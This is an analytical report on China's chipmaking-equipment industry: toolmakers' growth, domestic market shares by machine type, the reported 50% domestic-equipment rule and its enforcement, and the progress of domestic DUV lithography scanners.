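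Net profit is a poor guide to growth in toolmakers' equipment sales. AMEC's net profit rose by 241% in the first nine months of 2026, but about 60% of that profit came from one-off items, chiefly gains on shares in other companies, including Piotech, a direct competitor in which AMEC sold part of its holding. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found the same problem in first-half accounts. Nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by between 14% and 49%, but the two largest jumps in profit had little to do with selling equipment.

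Research spending is a better guide to what the companies can sell later. Naura's *2024年年度报告* (2025) reports research spending of 5.37 billion yuan in 2024, or 18% of revenue. The company spent slightly more than that in the first nine months of 2026. AMEC spent 3.2 billion yuan in those nine months, or 31% of revenue, and was developing more than 20 new machines.

The larger firms are also buying companies that make types of machine they lack. In 2025 Naura took control of Kingsemi, which makes resist-coating machines, with a stake of just under 18%. In the first half of 2026 AMEC took over Hangzhou Sizone, a maker of polishing machines. Piotech announced in June that it planned to buy control of Wuxi Shangji, which makes etching and deposition machines. Piotech's largest shareholder is the Big Fund, the Chinese state's investment fund for chips (Liu, 2026, *China chip toolmakers move to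 consolidate in self-reliance drive*). Takeovers raise the buyer's revenue without adding to China's output of machines, so company growth somewhat overstates national progress.

### What each machine has to do

Market share by type of machine avoids that problem. The world shares below come from CSET's September 2026 update, by Dohmen and Feldgoise.

| Type of machine | Chinese share of world sales, 2025 | Chinese share of the market in China, 2025 (Yole Group) | Other estimates for China |
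|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | Over 30%, with wafer thinning | – |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | Over 30% | MIR: etching 37%, cleaning 30% |
| Deposition | 9.8%, up 2.4 points | Over 30% | Bernstein: 27% |
| Ion implantation | Up 2.8 points | About 12% | – |
| Resist coating and developing | – | About 12% | Bernstein: low single digits |
| Inspection and measurement | – | About 12% | TrendForce: 25% |
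| Lithography | 0.2% | Under 5% | TrendForce: 18% |

**Etching.** An etching machine has to cut straight down through the exposed film, to the same depth across the whole wafer, and stop at the layer beneath. It uses high-energy plasma for deep holes in insulating films and low-energy plasma for finer work on silicon and metal. Flash memory needs the deepest etching because its makers stack hundreds of layers and then cut narrow holes through all of them. Etching has suited newcomers because a supplier can win orders for one step at a time, tuning the gases, pressure and power for that step while foreign machines do the rest. AMEC's founders also brought experience from Lam Research and Applied Materials.

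The domestic share of China's etching equipment purchases rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, according to the MIR figures in 芯智讯's article. AMEC says its etching machines cover more than 95% of applications, but that figure is not tied to a node. *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%* (杨, 2026) reports that the company has over 9,300 process stations, including those for deposition, in volume production on more than 220 lines in China and abroad. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) says that 5 nm production lines reportedly use AMEC's etching machines. That would show that the machines can do at least one step at 5 nm, but not how many of the hardest steps they do.

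**Cleaning and resist removal.** Cleaning gets harder as circuits shrink, because a drying liquid can pull narrow structures together until they collapse. The structures on older chips are sturdier. Chinese firms already had 23% of the home market in 2021, but they have gained only seven points since. ACM Research's machines work on 28 nm lines at the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, where TrendForce says they are in use more than 90% of the time.

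China gained much of its share of the market for machines that strip resist with plasma by buying a foreign company. CSET found that Chinese-owned firms had 35% of world sales in 2024, level with Japan, but the market was worth only about $300 million. The leading supplier, Mattson, was an American company until Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. The business is still expanding, and Yicai Global's *China’s E-Town Reports Solid Third-Quarter Earnings, Unveils USD270 Million Gear Capacity Expansion* (2026) describes plans for a new factory.

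**Deposition.** Deposition techniques vary widely in difficulty. In physical vapour deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal and they settle on the wafer. Naura raised its world share of these machines from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the wafer's surface to form a film. Chinese firms had 7% of that market in 2024. One common kind of chemical vapour deposition machine uses plasma to speed up the reaction. Piotech now supplies 30% of these machines on the production lines of the flash-memory maker YMTC, double its earlier share.

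Chinese firms made less than 1% of world sales of atomic layer deposition machines in 2024. Chips at 14 nm and below need these machines because their transistors have vertical surfaces that a film must cover evenly, to within a few atoms. AMEC says it has since put more than ten of its newer deposition machines on sale for advanced memory and logic, including some for atomic layers. China's overall share of deposition sales is weak evidence of whether such machines work well enough. That share also depends heavily on Naura, which made 65% of Chinese suppliers' deposition sales in 2025, according to Bernstein's review of that year's market.

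**Polishing.** CSET considers polishing machines less complex than most others in a fab. The machine presses the wafer against a turning pad and must remove the same thickness everywhere. Chinese firms' share of world sales rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it due to Hwatsing, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. 中财网 cites brokers' reports that Chinese fabs now use Hwatsing's machines in volume for advanced logic and memory, not just older chips, and that a leading logic manufacturer has placed a large order for a newer model.

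**Ion implantation.** An implanter has to filter out unwanted atoms with magnets and get the number, depth and angle of the rest right, because the fab cannot remove them from the silicon afterwards. Chinese firms lost world share in implanters between 2019 and 2024, then gained more share in 2025 than in any other type of machine. Much of the change is probably due to a new entrant, Naura, which booked its first implanter revenue that year and took 27% of Chinese suppliers' sales. The published shares don't separate implanters for older chips from those for advanced ones.

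**Resist coating and developing.** These machines spin a liquid onto the wafer and bake it, and a small error in temperature changes the width of the printed lines. The machine usually connects directly to the scanner, the most expensive machine in the fab, so a breakdown leaves the scanner idle too. Switching from Tokyo Electron to an untried supplier is therefore a large risk for a small saving. Kingsemi, the leading Chinese maker, is far behind Tokyo Electron on either estimate of the Chinese share, which Yole puts at about 12% and Bernstein at only a few per cent.

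**Inspection and measurement.** An inspection machine may have to find a flaw 30 nm wide on a wafer ten million times wider, without holding up production. The optics are difficult, and the software has to distinguish real defects from harmless variation. Suppliers improve that software with examples from customers' production lines, which gives an advantage to KLA, whose machines are in nearly all the leading fabs. A poor inspection machine is also hard to recognise, because the defects it misses show up only when the finished chips fail. Skyverse, a Chinese specialist, has growing sales but still lost 95 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Yole says Chinese fabs still depend on imports for high-end machines.

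**Lithography.** Chinese firms sell mainly to packaging plants, which Yole includes and CSET's 0.2% leaves out.

**Packaging and test.** Chinese firms lost world share in every major category of packaging and test equipment in 2025. Over the previous five years, they had gained five percentage points in test equipment and four in machines for advanced packaging. They are strongest in testers for the simplest chips, where they had 69% of world sales in 2024, compared with 5% in testers for complex processors, where demand from AI is strongest. Changchuan grew 57% in 2026, which suggests that the setback in test equipment may not last.

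### How a machine gets onto a production line

Chinese fabs test a new domestic machine before using it in production. According to Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026), Piotech usually needs three to six months to deliver a machine, and customers then take another three to 24 months to approve it. The toolmaker installs and adjusts the machine, and the fab checks that it meets its specifications. Engineers typically start with blank test wafers, measuring how even the film or etched surface is and how many particles the machine leaves behind. They then run part of a batch of real wafers through the new machine and the rest through one they already trust, and compare the finished chips. If the yields match over enough batches, the fab accepts the machine for that step. Using the machine for another step or in another fab usually requires new trials.

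The toolmaker carries much of the cost. It normally records the sale only after final acceptance, and it may have to replace inadequate parts before then. The delay shows in ACM Research's Shanghai accounts for 2026, where shipments rose by 34% and revenue by only 12%.

Fabs hesitate because a fault in a machine can lose them more money than a lower purchase price saves. Suppose an etching machine processes ten wafers an hour and has a fault that nobody notices for a week. It spoils 1,680 wafers, and if each is worth $3,000, the loss is about $5 million. A 20% discount on a $5 million machine saves $1 million. The discount is therefore worth taking only if the fab thinks the chance of such an accident is well below one in five, even without counting late deliveries to its own customers. Such faults may take weeks to surface, because a wafer still has hundreds of steps to go through.

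This hesitation can keep a competent supplier out of the market, because it needs production data to improve its machine and cannot get them until a fab takes the risk of using it. The export controls have weakened that barrier, since a fab that can no longer buy the American machine has little to lose by testing a Chinese one. CSET expects such fabs to develop machines jointly with domestic suppliers. The equipment shortage caused by AI investment also helps Chinese suppliers. ETNews' *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* (2026) reports that delivery times for new machines have lengthened worldwide and even used ones are becoming scarce, and expects Chinese machines to reach production lines sooner as a result.

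### The weakest step

A wafer has to pass through every step, so a fab can finish no more wafers than its slowest step can handle. If it has only Chinese machines,

monthly output ≤ the lowest value, over all steps, of (wafers the Chinese machines can process in a month ÷ times each wafer needs that step)

A localisation rate is an average over types of machine, weighted by price, and an average can be high while the lowest value is close to zero. Take a planned fab that is meant to produce 10,000 wafers a month and would spend a quarter of its equipment budget on lithography. Suppose that Chinese firms can supply all the other machines, but only enough scanners for 100 wafers a month. If Chinese and foreign machines cost the same, the fab's localisation rate is

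75% × 100% + 25% × 1% = 75.25%

and without imports its output is 1% of the plan. Now suppose instead that Chinese firms can supply a fifth of the machines of every type. The localisation rate falls to 20%, but the fab can produce 2,000 wafers a month, twenty times as many.

China in 2025 was closer to the first case. Most estimates by value put the overall localisation rate at 21% to 23%, but Yole's figure for lithography was under 5%, and little of that was for printing circuits in fabs. Figures for broad categories can also hide the lack of a particular machine. A 30% share in deposition does not help a 7 nm fab that cannot get a Chinese machine to deposit atomic layers. AMEC's machines cover 95% of etching applications, but a fab limited to them would still have to stop production if one of the remaining 5% were indispensable.

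However, these shares measure sales, which can understate what a supplier is able to produce. A Chinese supplier may have 12% of a market because fabs prefer the foreign product, and could sell far more if fabs couldn't buy it. The jump in ion implanters shows how quickly a share can rise once a large company enters the market. The figures therefore indicate which steps are likely to be bottlenecks, but not exactly how much they would limit output.

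A more important objection is that Chinese fabs could divide the work between domestic machines and the foreign ones they already own. Say that a fab owns enough foreign etching machines for 10,000 wafers a month, and that each wafer needs 100 etching steps of equal length. Chinese machines can do 80 of the steps. If the fab adds Chinese machines with the same total capacity, it can give them easy steps, keep the foreign ones available for the hard steps and double its output to 20,000 wafers. With enough Chinese machines for all the easy steps, the foreign ones could concentrate on the 20 hard steps and support 50,000 wafers a month. The general rule is

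highest output = present output ÷ share of the foreign machines' work that only they can do

so a Chinese machine that cannot do the hardest work may still be very valuable.

In practice the gain would be smaller. The fab has to requalify each foreign machine that it moves to a different step, and some machines are built for one material and cannot easily switch. The foreign machines also have to keep running for years on whatever parts and service remain available. If they already do only work that no Chinese machine can do, the share in the formula is 100% and the fab gains nothing. This may be true of the scanners that print the finest layers. A company building its first fab has no foreign machines to share the work with, unless it can find used ones. For other chipmakers, each foreign machine bought today raises the number of wafers that Chinese machines can help to make later. That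 is a good reason to develop domestic machines and keep buying foreign ones for as long as possible, the strategy industry executives described to Nikkei.

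## The rule that half of new equipment must be Chinese

Chinese officials reportedly expect any chipmaker that builds or expands a fab to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese makers. They have not published the rule, which became known through Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The article relies on three unnamed people familiar with the matter, and China's industry ministry did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

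### How officials apply it

According to Reuters' sources, a chipmaker seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must prove through procurement tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese-made. In a tender, suppliers bid to provide a machine and the buyer picks a winner, so officials can see who will supply the machine before it reaches the fab. Officials typically reject applications below 50%, but make allowances when Chinese machines are in short supply. They also relax the requirement for advanced production lines, because Chinese firms do not yet make all the machines those lines need. One source said officials prefer a share much higher than 50% and eventually want plants to use only domestic equipment.

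Fabs making older chips therefore face the strictest version of the rule, even though they can still buy most foreign machines. A 7 nm fab gets more leeway, but the export controls already push it towards Chinese machines. The rule mostly forces purchases that do not directly offset the controls, though they may help indirectly if Chinese toolmakers learn enough in older fabs to supply advanced ones.

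Reuters does not specify whether "half" refers to money or to machines. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* describes it as half of equipment spending, but its account of the rule comes from Reuters. If a Chinese machine costs on average 55% as much as a foreign one, as in the earlier illustration, a fab with equal numbers of each spends about 35% of its equipment budget on Chinese machines. To spend half, it needs about 65 Chinese machines in every 100.

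### Signs of enforcement in 2026

The best evidence concerns the flash-memory maker YMTC. In April 2026 Reuters reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Chinese firms had supplied more than half of the equipment for its third fab in Wuhan. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* calls this the first leading-edge memory plant built to comply with the rule. However, the Reuters article does not mention the rule, and YMTC had its own reasons to buy Chinese equipment. It has been on the Entity List since December 2022. Even in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working full-time to remove American technology, according to a Nikkei Asia report that CSIS cites. Officials may also have approved the third fab before they began to apply the rule, since the building was complete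 by April.

YMTC wants a still higher share of Chinese equipment in its fourth fab. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) gives a target of up to 70%. *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026), a Brazilian account of a Reuters report, gives a minimum of 60% and says that construction should start in 2027 and that YMTC has not yet placed formal orders. YMTC's plan fits the claim that officials want more than 50%, but the company could still change it.

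A flash-memory fab can also reach a high domestic share more easily than a fab for advanced logic chips. Tom's Hardware explains that each new generation of flash memory adds layers instead of shrinking the pattern, so most of the extra work goes to etching and deposition machines, where Chinese firms are strong. YMTC still imports lithography and inspection machines. If these take a quarter of a fab's budget and are all foreign, the fab reaches 50% by value when two-thirds of its other spending goes to Chinese firms, but needs 93% of that spending to go to them to reach 70%. If they took more than 30% of the budget, the fab could not reach 70%.

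It is still uncertain how strictly officials enforce the rule. Better evidence of enforcement would be a rejected application, or an older-chip fab that went above 50% although it could buy foreign machines freely. None of the 2026 reports on YMTC identifies a plant that officials turned down. Imports fell in early 2026, but mainly in lithography and inspection, where fabs would find it hardest to switch to Chinese machines. The rule could explain Chinese toolmakers' record orders, but so could the boom in AI chips. In November, *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격*, by the South Korean journalist 임 (2026), called the 50% share an informal recommendation, which is milder than what Reuters' sources described.

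### A decade of targets

The government had been setting targets for domestic equipment for ten years before Reuters reported the rule. CSIS lists the five targets in the 2015 roadmap. A later CSIS paper, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, gives a general target of 30% for 2025. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) reports the 70% target for 2027 second-hand, from the Japanese news site Newsswitch.

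| Target | Deadline | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of equipment for 90–32 nm chips | Before 2020 | Almost certainly missed | Yole puts the share of all equipment at 8% in 2021 |
| 50% of 90 nm lithography machines | Before 2020 | Almost certainly missed | Yole puts the share of all lithography below 5% even in 2025 |
| 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm chips | Before 2025 | Unverifiable | The main published rates do not separate these nodes |
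| Domestic immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | Missed, if prototypes do not count | TrendForce: SMEE's machine still in verification in February 2026 |
| 30% of all equipment | 2025 | Met by installation, missed by value | 35% by installation, 21% to 23% in most estimates by value |
| 70% of equipment for older chips | 2027 | Not yet due, and unverifiable as an official target | No published document |
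| Domestic EUV machines | Before 2030 | Not yet due | TrendForce: a prototype exists, with working chips planned for 2028 |

The first target is hard to check exactly because it covers only some nodes. But if Chinese firms had 8% of the whole market in 2021, then even if they sold nothing for other nodes, they could have supplied half of the equipment for 90–32 nm chips only if that equipment made up no more than 16% of all spending. There are only scattered reports on equipment for 20–14 nm chips. Reuters' sources said in December 2025 that Naura had recently put etching machines into use at 14 nm, while TrendForce reported two months later that SMIC was still verifying AMEC's 14 nm equipment. Even success in etching would not show that Chinese firms supplied 30% of all machines at that node.

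The general 30% target for 2025 may be a misreading. CSIS's paper on localisation says China exceeded it, reaching 35%, but the only 30% target in the institute's earlier list is the much harder one for 20–14 nm equipment. In September 2024, Bernstein's analysts thought China might miss the roadmap's goals for equipment while beating those for chip design and manufacturing.

The 70% target for 2027 looks ambitious beside Bernstein's forecast that Chinese firms will supply 34% of all equipment that year. Equipment for older logic chips made up about 41% of spending in 2025. If that proportion held and Chinese firms supplied 70% of it, those sales alone would give a national rate of 29%. Bernstein's forecast would then leave them less than a tenth of the rest of the market. That is hard to believe when YMTC already buys half of its new machines from Chinese suppliers, so either the target is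 too high or the forecast is too low.

The 50% rule also sets a share that each applicant must reach and penalizes those that fall short. A fab that preferred foreign machines could ignore a national target, because such a target doesn't bind individual companies.

### State money on both sides of the sale

China's chip industry has received an estimated $150 billion of public funding since 2014, according to CSIS's localisation paper. Some of it goes through the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. The fund's third phase, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($49 billion) of capital, according to Reuters. The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, more than its 2020 revenue. The state also provides tax breaks, free land and grants. It finances equipment makers' customers too, such as YMTC, which started in 2016 with strong backing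 from the local government and state investment funds.

These totals also cover fabs and chip designers, so they do not show how much toolmakers received. CSIS's earlier paper claims that equipment firms have benefited from "hundreds of billions of dollars" in state investment, tax credits and subsidies. This seems far too high, given that Bernstein estimates Chinese toolmakers' sales to fabs in China at only about $30 billion between 2017 and 2025.

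Funding helps a toolmaker develop a machine but gives fabs no reason to risk their wafers on it. CSIS's localisation paper says that the domestic share remained limited through 2021, despite years of state support, because chipmakers did not want the machines. A purchase rule addresses that reluctance directly by requiring chipmakers to buy domestic equipment.

### What a quota gives toolmakers

Under a quota, a chipmaker that hesitates to try Chinese machines risks losing approval for the whole plant. More Chinese machines are therefore used on production lines, which gives their makers the production data they lacked. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance".

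Naura is now testing etching machines on SMIC's 7 nm line, and one of Reuters' sources said the 50% rule had sped up Naura's progress. That is doubtful, because officials had been telling applicants about the rule only "in recent months", a short time to develop an etching machine, and they relax it for advanced lines. The former employee dated the change at SMIC to the American restrictions of 2023, which left Chinese fabs no other choice.

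Trials may also have become quicker. TrendForce, again citing Newsswitch, reports that fabs often approve Chinese machines within about a year, faster than they approve foreign ones. The faster approval could mean either that fabs and toolmakers work together more closely, or that fabs under pressure to buy Chinese accept machines they would once have rejected.

### How the rate can rise faster than capability

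A fab can meet the quota by buying Chinese machines and leaving them idle. Suppose it needs $1 billion of equipment and is willing to use Chinese machines for $400 million of that. If officials count by value, it can reach 50% by buying another $200 million of Chinese machines, which raises its bill by a fifth and adds no output. If officials count machines, the fab can spend much less by buying the cheapest Chinese ones. With 40 Chinese machines out of 100, it would need 20 more, which would cost $20 million at $1 million each. None of the reports on the rule describes a fab doing this, and a fab would do it only if approval were worth more to it than the extra machines cost.

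Companies could also get around the rule by using stockpiled equipment. CSIS found that by 2024 Chinese fabs had bought so much foreign equipment ahead of expected controls that many machines were probably not yet installed. A company could put its stored foreign machines into a new plant and hold tenders only for the rest. If officials counted only the tendered equipment, the company could meet the rule by buying half of that from Chinese suppliers, even though less than half of the plant's equipment would be Chinese.

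The number of orders can also mislead. Reuters reported that state-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. That averages about 2 million yuan, or under $300,000, per order. Tom's Hardware calculates that the total would buy about eight of ASML's KrF scanners, an older type that costs around $14.5 million each. Most of the orders must therefore have been for parts or small machines.

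Even a fab that uses everything it buys will start with the steps where switching is easiest. 이 interprets the Chinese data as showing that fabs are filling up first with the machines that are least difficult to develop. Naura, for instance, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. These furnaces heat wafers to grow an insulating film or spread added atoms through the silicon. If a fab spent equally on ten types of machine, and good Chinese versions of five were available, it could go from 0% to 50% by switching those five, without any Chinese firm learning to make something new.

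In this example, each step above 50% requires a Chinese version of a machine that is harder to make, so a higher quota would reduce dependence more if officials enforced it. Sales of machines that are easier to make can also pay for research on difficult ones, but that benefit takes years to appear and is not reflected in the purchase rate.

A quota also does not ensure quality. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026) reports that China released its first quality-management standard for chipmaking equipment and parts on 24 November 2026, and that Naura led the work on it. The industry had previously relied on general manufacturing standards. Caixin's *中国发首部半导体设备和零部件质量标准* (2026) reports that differences in quality management have become more visible as the number of suppliers has grown. The standard sets requirements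 for testing parts, grading suppliers and keeping deliveries steady, but small production runs and the cost of quality control will make it hard to apply.

### Why the national rate stays below 50%

The rule covers equipment for new capacity, while the localisation rate covers all the equipment that fabs in China buy, including replacements and upgrades at existing fabs. 임 notes that switching suppliers at an existing fab is expensive and can lower yield, whereas a new fab can plan for Chinese machines from the start. Plants approved before the rule may keep buying equipment for years, and advanced lines get exemptions. Samsung and SK Hynix import American machines for their Chinese fabs under annual licences from Washington, and Reuters does not specify whether the rule applies to foreign owners.

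The calculation below uses Bernstein's breakdown of 2025 spending. It assumes that four-fifths of spending on older logic and memory is for new capacity, and that this four-fifths meets the quota exactly. The other percentages are also assumptions.

| Purchases | Spending ($ billion) | Chinese share | Chinese sales ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity for older logic and memory | 22.6 | 50% | 11.3 |
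| Existing fabs for older logic and memory | 5.7 | 20% | 1.1 |
| Advanced logic | 19.2 | 20% | 3.8 |
| Foreign-owned fabs | 2.1 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Total | 49.6 | 33% | About 16 |

Even with full compliance, the national rate by value is only a third. It would be higher if fabs went well beyond the minimum, as YMTC plans to, and lower if officials counted machines instead of spending.

The Chinese share of all machines in the fabs would rise more slowly still. Chinese toolmakers received about 13% of what fabs spent on equipment between 2017 and 2025. If fabs spent $50 billion a year from 2026 and half of it went to Chinese toolmakers, their share of everything bought since 2017 would reach only 28% by the end of 2028.

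YMTC's figures show the same effect. Chinese firms supplied about 20% of the equipment in its first two fabs, according to 임, and those fabs can process some 200,000 wafers a month. A third fab should add 50,000 by the end of 2027. If half of its equipment is Chinese and each fab needs the same amount of equipment per wafer, the Chinese share of equipment across all three will be 26%. Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs* puts the present Chinese share of YMTC's equipment at about 45%, the highest of any Chinese chipmaker. That figure probably covers only recent purchases, because the article also says that YMTC built its first two fabs largely with Western equipment.

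## Lithography: what China can build and what its machines can do

Even YMTC still imports its lithography machines, but that could change. A state-owned company in Shanghai has reportedly begun producing immersion DUV scanners. Neither the company nor its customers have published any measure of how well the scanners work.

### How an immersion scanner works

The light comes from a laser that uses a gas mixture including argon and fluorine and emits thousands of 193 nm pulses a second. Lenses and mirrors shape the pulses into an even strip of light and send it through the mask, which carries the pattern at four times its final size. Below the mask, a column of very finely polished lenses shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer.

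The strip covers only part of the mask, so the mask slides through it while the wafer slides the opposite way at a quarter of the speed. The scanner then moves the wafer to the next field and repeats the process, roughly a hundred times per wafer. Modern scanners have two moving platforms, or stages. While the wafer on one is under the lens, sensors on the other side of the machine measure the next wafer's height and find its alignment marks, so the scanner can correct its aim in advance.

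The effect of the water film follows from the formula for numerical aperture:

numerical aperture = n × sin θ

where θ is half the angle of the cone of light and n is the refractive index, a measure of how strongly a material bends light. Air has an index of 1, so no dry lens can exceed a numerical aperture of 1, and the best reach about 0.93. Water has an index of 1.44 at this wavelength, which allows about 1.35. The water also creates new problems. The wafer moves under the lens at around a metre per second, and a bubble in the film or a stray drop on the wafer can spoil the pattern.

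### What a fab needs from a scanner

Resolution, the narrowest line a scanner can print in one exposure, gets the most attention. It is about 38 nm for immersion machines. A "28 nm-class" scanner is one that can make chips at the 28 nm node without multipatterning, though it does not print lines 28 nm wide. The closest wires at that node are about 90 nm apart. ASML's immersion lenses reached a numerical aperture of 1.35 in 2007 and have stayed there, so its newest immersion machines print lines about as narrow as its 2007 machines did. ASML has since made its machines more accurate, faster and more dependable.

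Accuracy here means overlay, or how precisely the scanner lines up one pattern with those already on the wafer. Throughput is the number of wafers it exposes per hour. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives an overlay of 2.5 nm and a throughput of 330 wafers an hour for ASML's current immersion machines. At that speed the scanner has 11 seconds for each wafer, or about a tenth of a second for each field, including time to move between fields.

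Reliability covers how much of the time the scanner runs and how consistent its results are. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), considers reliability an especially hard test for a new immersion machine, which has to run around the clock for a year. A prototype can pass on resolution with a single good wafer, but a fab has to run thousands of wafers to measure the other qualities.

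### Why multipatterning raises the standard

Suppose a fab is printing wires 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, so their centres are 40 nm apart. It splits the pattern between two masks, each with lines 80 nm apart centre to centre, and prints the second set in the gaps of the first. If the second exposure lands 2.5 nm off target, each wire from the second mask has a 17.5 nm gap on one side and a 22.5 nm gap on the other. An error of 15 nm would narrow one gap to 5 nm, and neighbouring wires could short-circuit. If one exposure could print all the wires, an overlay error would shift them together and the gaps would stay the same.

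Multipatterning with a film on the sides of the lines avoids part of this problem, because the film's thickness sets the spacing. But it still needs extra exposures to cut the long lines into separate wires, and each cut has to hit the right line without damaging its neighbours.

Each extra exposure adds another chance of error, as Tom's Hardware notes in an article on China's upgrades to older ASML scanners. If a chip needs 40 critical exposures and each has a 99% chance of being good enough, about 67% of chips (0.99^40) pass all 40. At 95% per exposure, only 13% do. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not, but it shows how a scanner that is adequate for a simple chip can be nearly useless for a complicated one.

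Multipatterning also takes more scanner time. A layer that needs three exposures goes through the scanner three times, so the fab loses three times as many hours to a slow machine on that layer as it would with one exposure.

### SMEE and the machine that fabs did not want

SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography developers, was founded in 2002. The 863 Program, a state technology plan, assigned it to build a dry scanner that uses 193 nm light. SMEE fell well short, and the state started a new push in 2008, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. In the early 2010s SMEE sold about $50 million worth of a simpler KrF scanner, which uses 248 nm light, then dropped it because too few customers were interested.

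SMEE built a prototype of its 90 nm machine, the SSA600, in 2011. The AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of it, but Tom's Hardware reports that it was in mass production in May 2025 and calls it the most advanced machine SMEE ships. Either way, few fabs can have bought it, because all Chinese firms together had only 0.2% of world lithography sales in 2025. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics rather than industrial engineers had checked the country's scanners, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab.

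Fabs could buy better scanners from ASML, so they had little reason to risk buying SMEE's. SMEE found most of its customers in chip packaging, where the patterns are much coarser. In 2025 it moved its packaging business into a separate company, AMIES, to concentrate on scanners for fabs. The split makes SMEE's ranking among the world's 20 largest toolmakers even harder to explain, unless the ranking also counted AMIES.

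Reports that SMEE has built a 28 nm-class immersion scanner, the SSA800, have circulated since December 2023, when one of the company's shareholders announced online that it had succeeded. The post soon disappeared. Two years later the science ministry published a contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number, which revived the rumours, but the machine turned out to be another KrF scanner. Tom's Hardware reports that it cost about 110 million yuan ($16 million) and has a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, the same error that nearly closed the gap between wires in the example above. The contract suggests what SMEE could promise to deliver, but it is weak evidence about the company's prototypes because the buyer may not have needed anything better.

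### Yuliangsheng's prototype at SMIC

The second developer, Yuliangsheng, started in Shanghai in 2022 and seems to have overtaken SMEE. It belongs to the network of companies around Huawei through SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker staffed largely by former Huawei engineers. SiCarrier showed about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, three months after the United States put it on the Entity List. By September it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan in orders.

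That same month, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. According to the Tom's Hardware article *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool*, the machine was designed for 28 nm-class chips but could reach 7 nm or even 5 nm with multipatterning. Yuliangsheng may have delivered three machines for testing by the end of 2025, though nobody has confirmed this. The AI Futures Project points out that little is known about how many wafers SMIC ran through the scanner or which steps SMIC used it for. The steps matter because printing a few undemanding layers is much weaker evidence of the scanner's ability than printing the finest ones.

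The Financial Times compared the scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. The AI Futures Project rates the 2025 prototype slightly lower, on par with ASML's 2007 machines, and expects an improved version in 2027 to be comparable to the 1950i. By either estimate, the Chinese machine is well over a decade behind ASML's.

The comparison also casts doubt on the 7 nm claim. The 1950i could make chips down to 22 nm with double patterning. ASML's 7 nm-capable model, the NXT:1980Di, came out in 2015, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018. The 1980Di has the same numerical aperture as the 1950i, so its advantage is mostly in speed and overlay (how accurately it aligns one exposure with another). A Chinese copy of the 1950i could therefore print the separate exposures of a 7 nm layer but align them too poorly, or work too slowly, to make the chips in quantity.

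### Aishengna and the start of production

On 27 July 2026 the American technology news outlet The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion DUV scanners (*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*). A day later Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*).

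Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. Potkin's source said the company had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Corporate and recruitment records show Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address, which supports the Yuliangsheng part of that account.

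The plan is to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The intended buyers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, and Tom's Hardware says they will use the first machines for testing on their production lines, not for volume output. Calling this "mass production" overstates it. ASML supplies about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, so five machines equal about 4% of that and 20 about 15%.

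Even 20 may be optimistic, because many critical components still come from Japan. Tom's Hardware reports that supplier delays limited the 2026 plan to five machines, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) also says that China still relies on outside suppliers for key parts. The trade publication All About Industries says it is unclear which of the main components are Chinese. A scanner assembled in Shanghai would reduce China's dependence on ASML, but new controls on its Japanese parts could still stop production.

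Potkin's source conceded that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Two days after the Reuters article, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five systems and that fabs were testing them. The Information had expected deliveries later in the year. Chipmakers may have received the machines earlier than The Information's sources knew, or DIGITIMES may have counted test machines that Yuliangsheng had delivered earlier. No test results have become public since.

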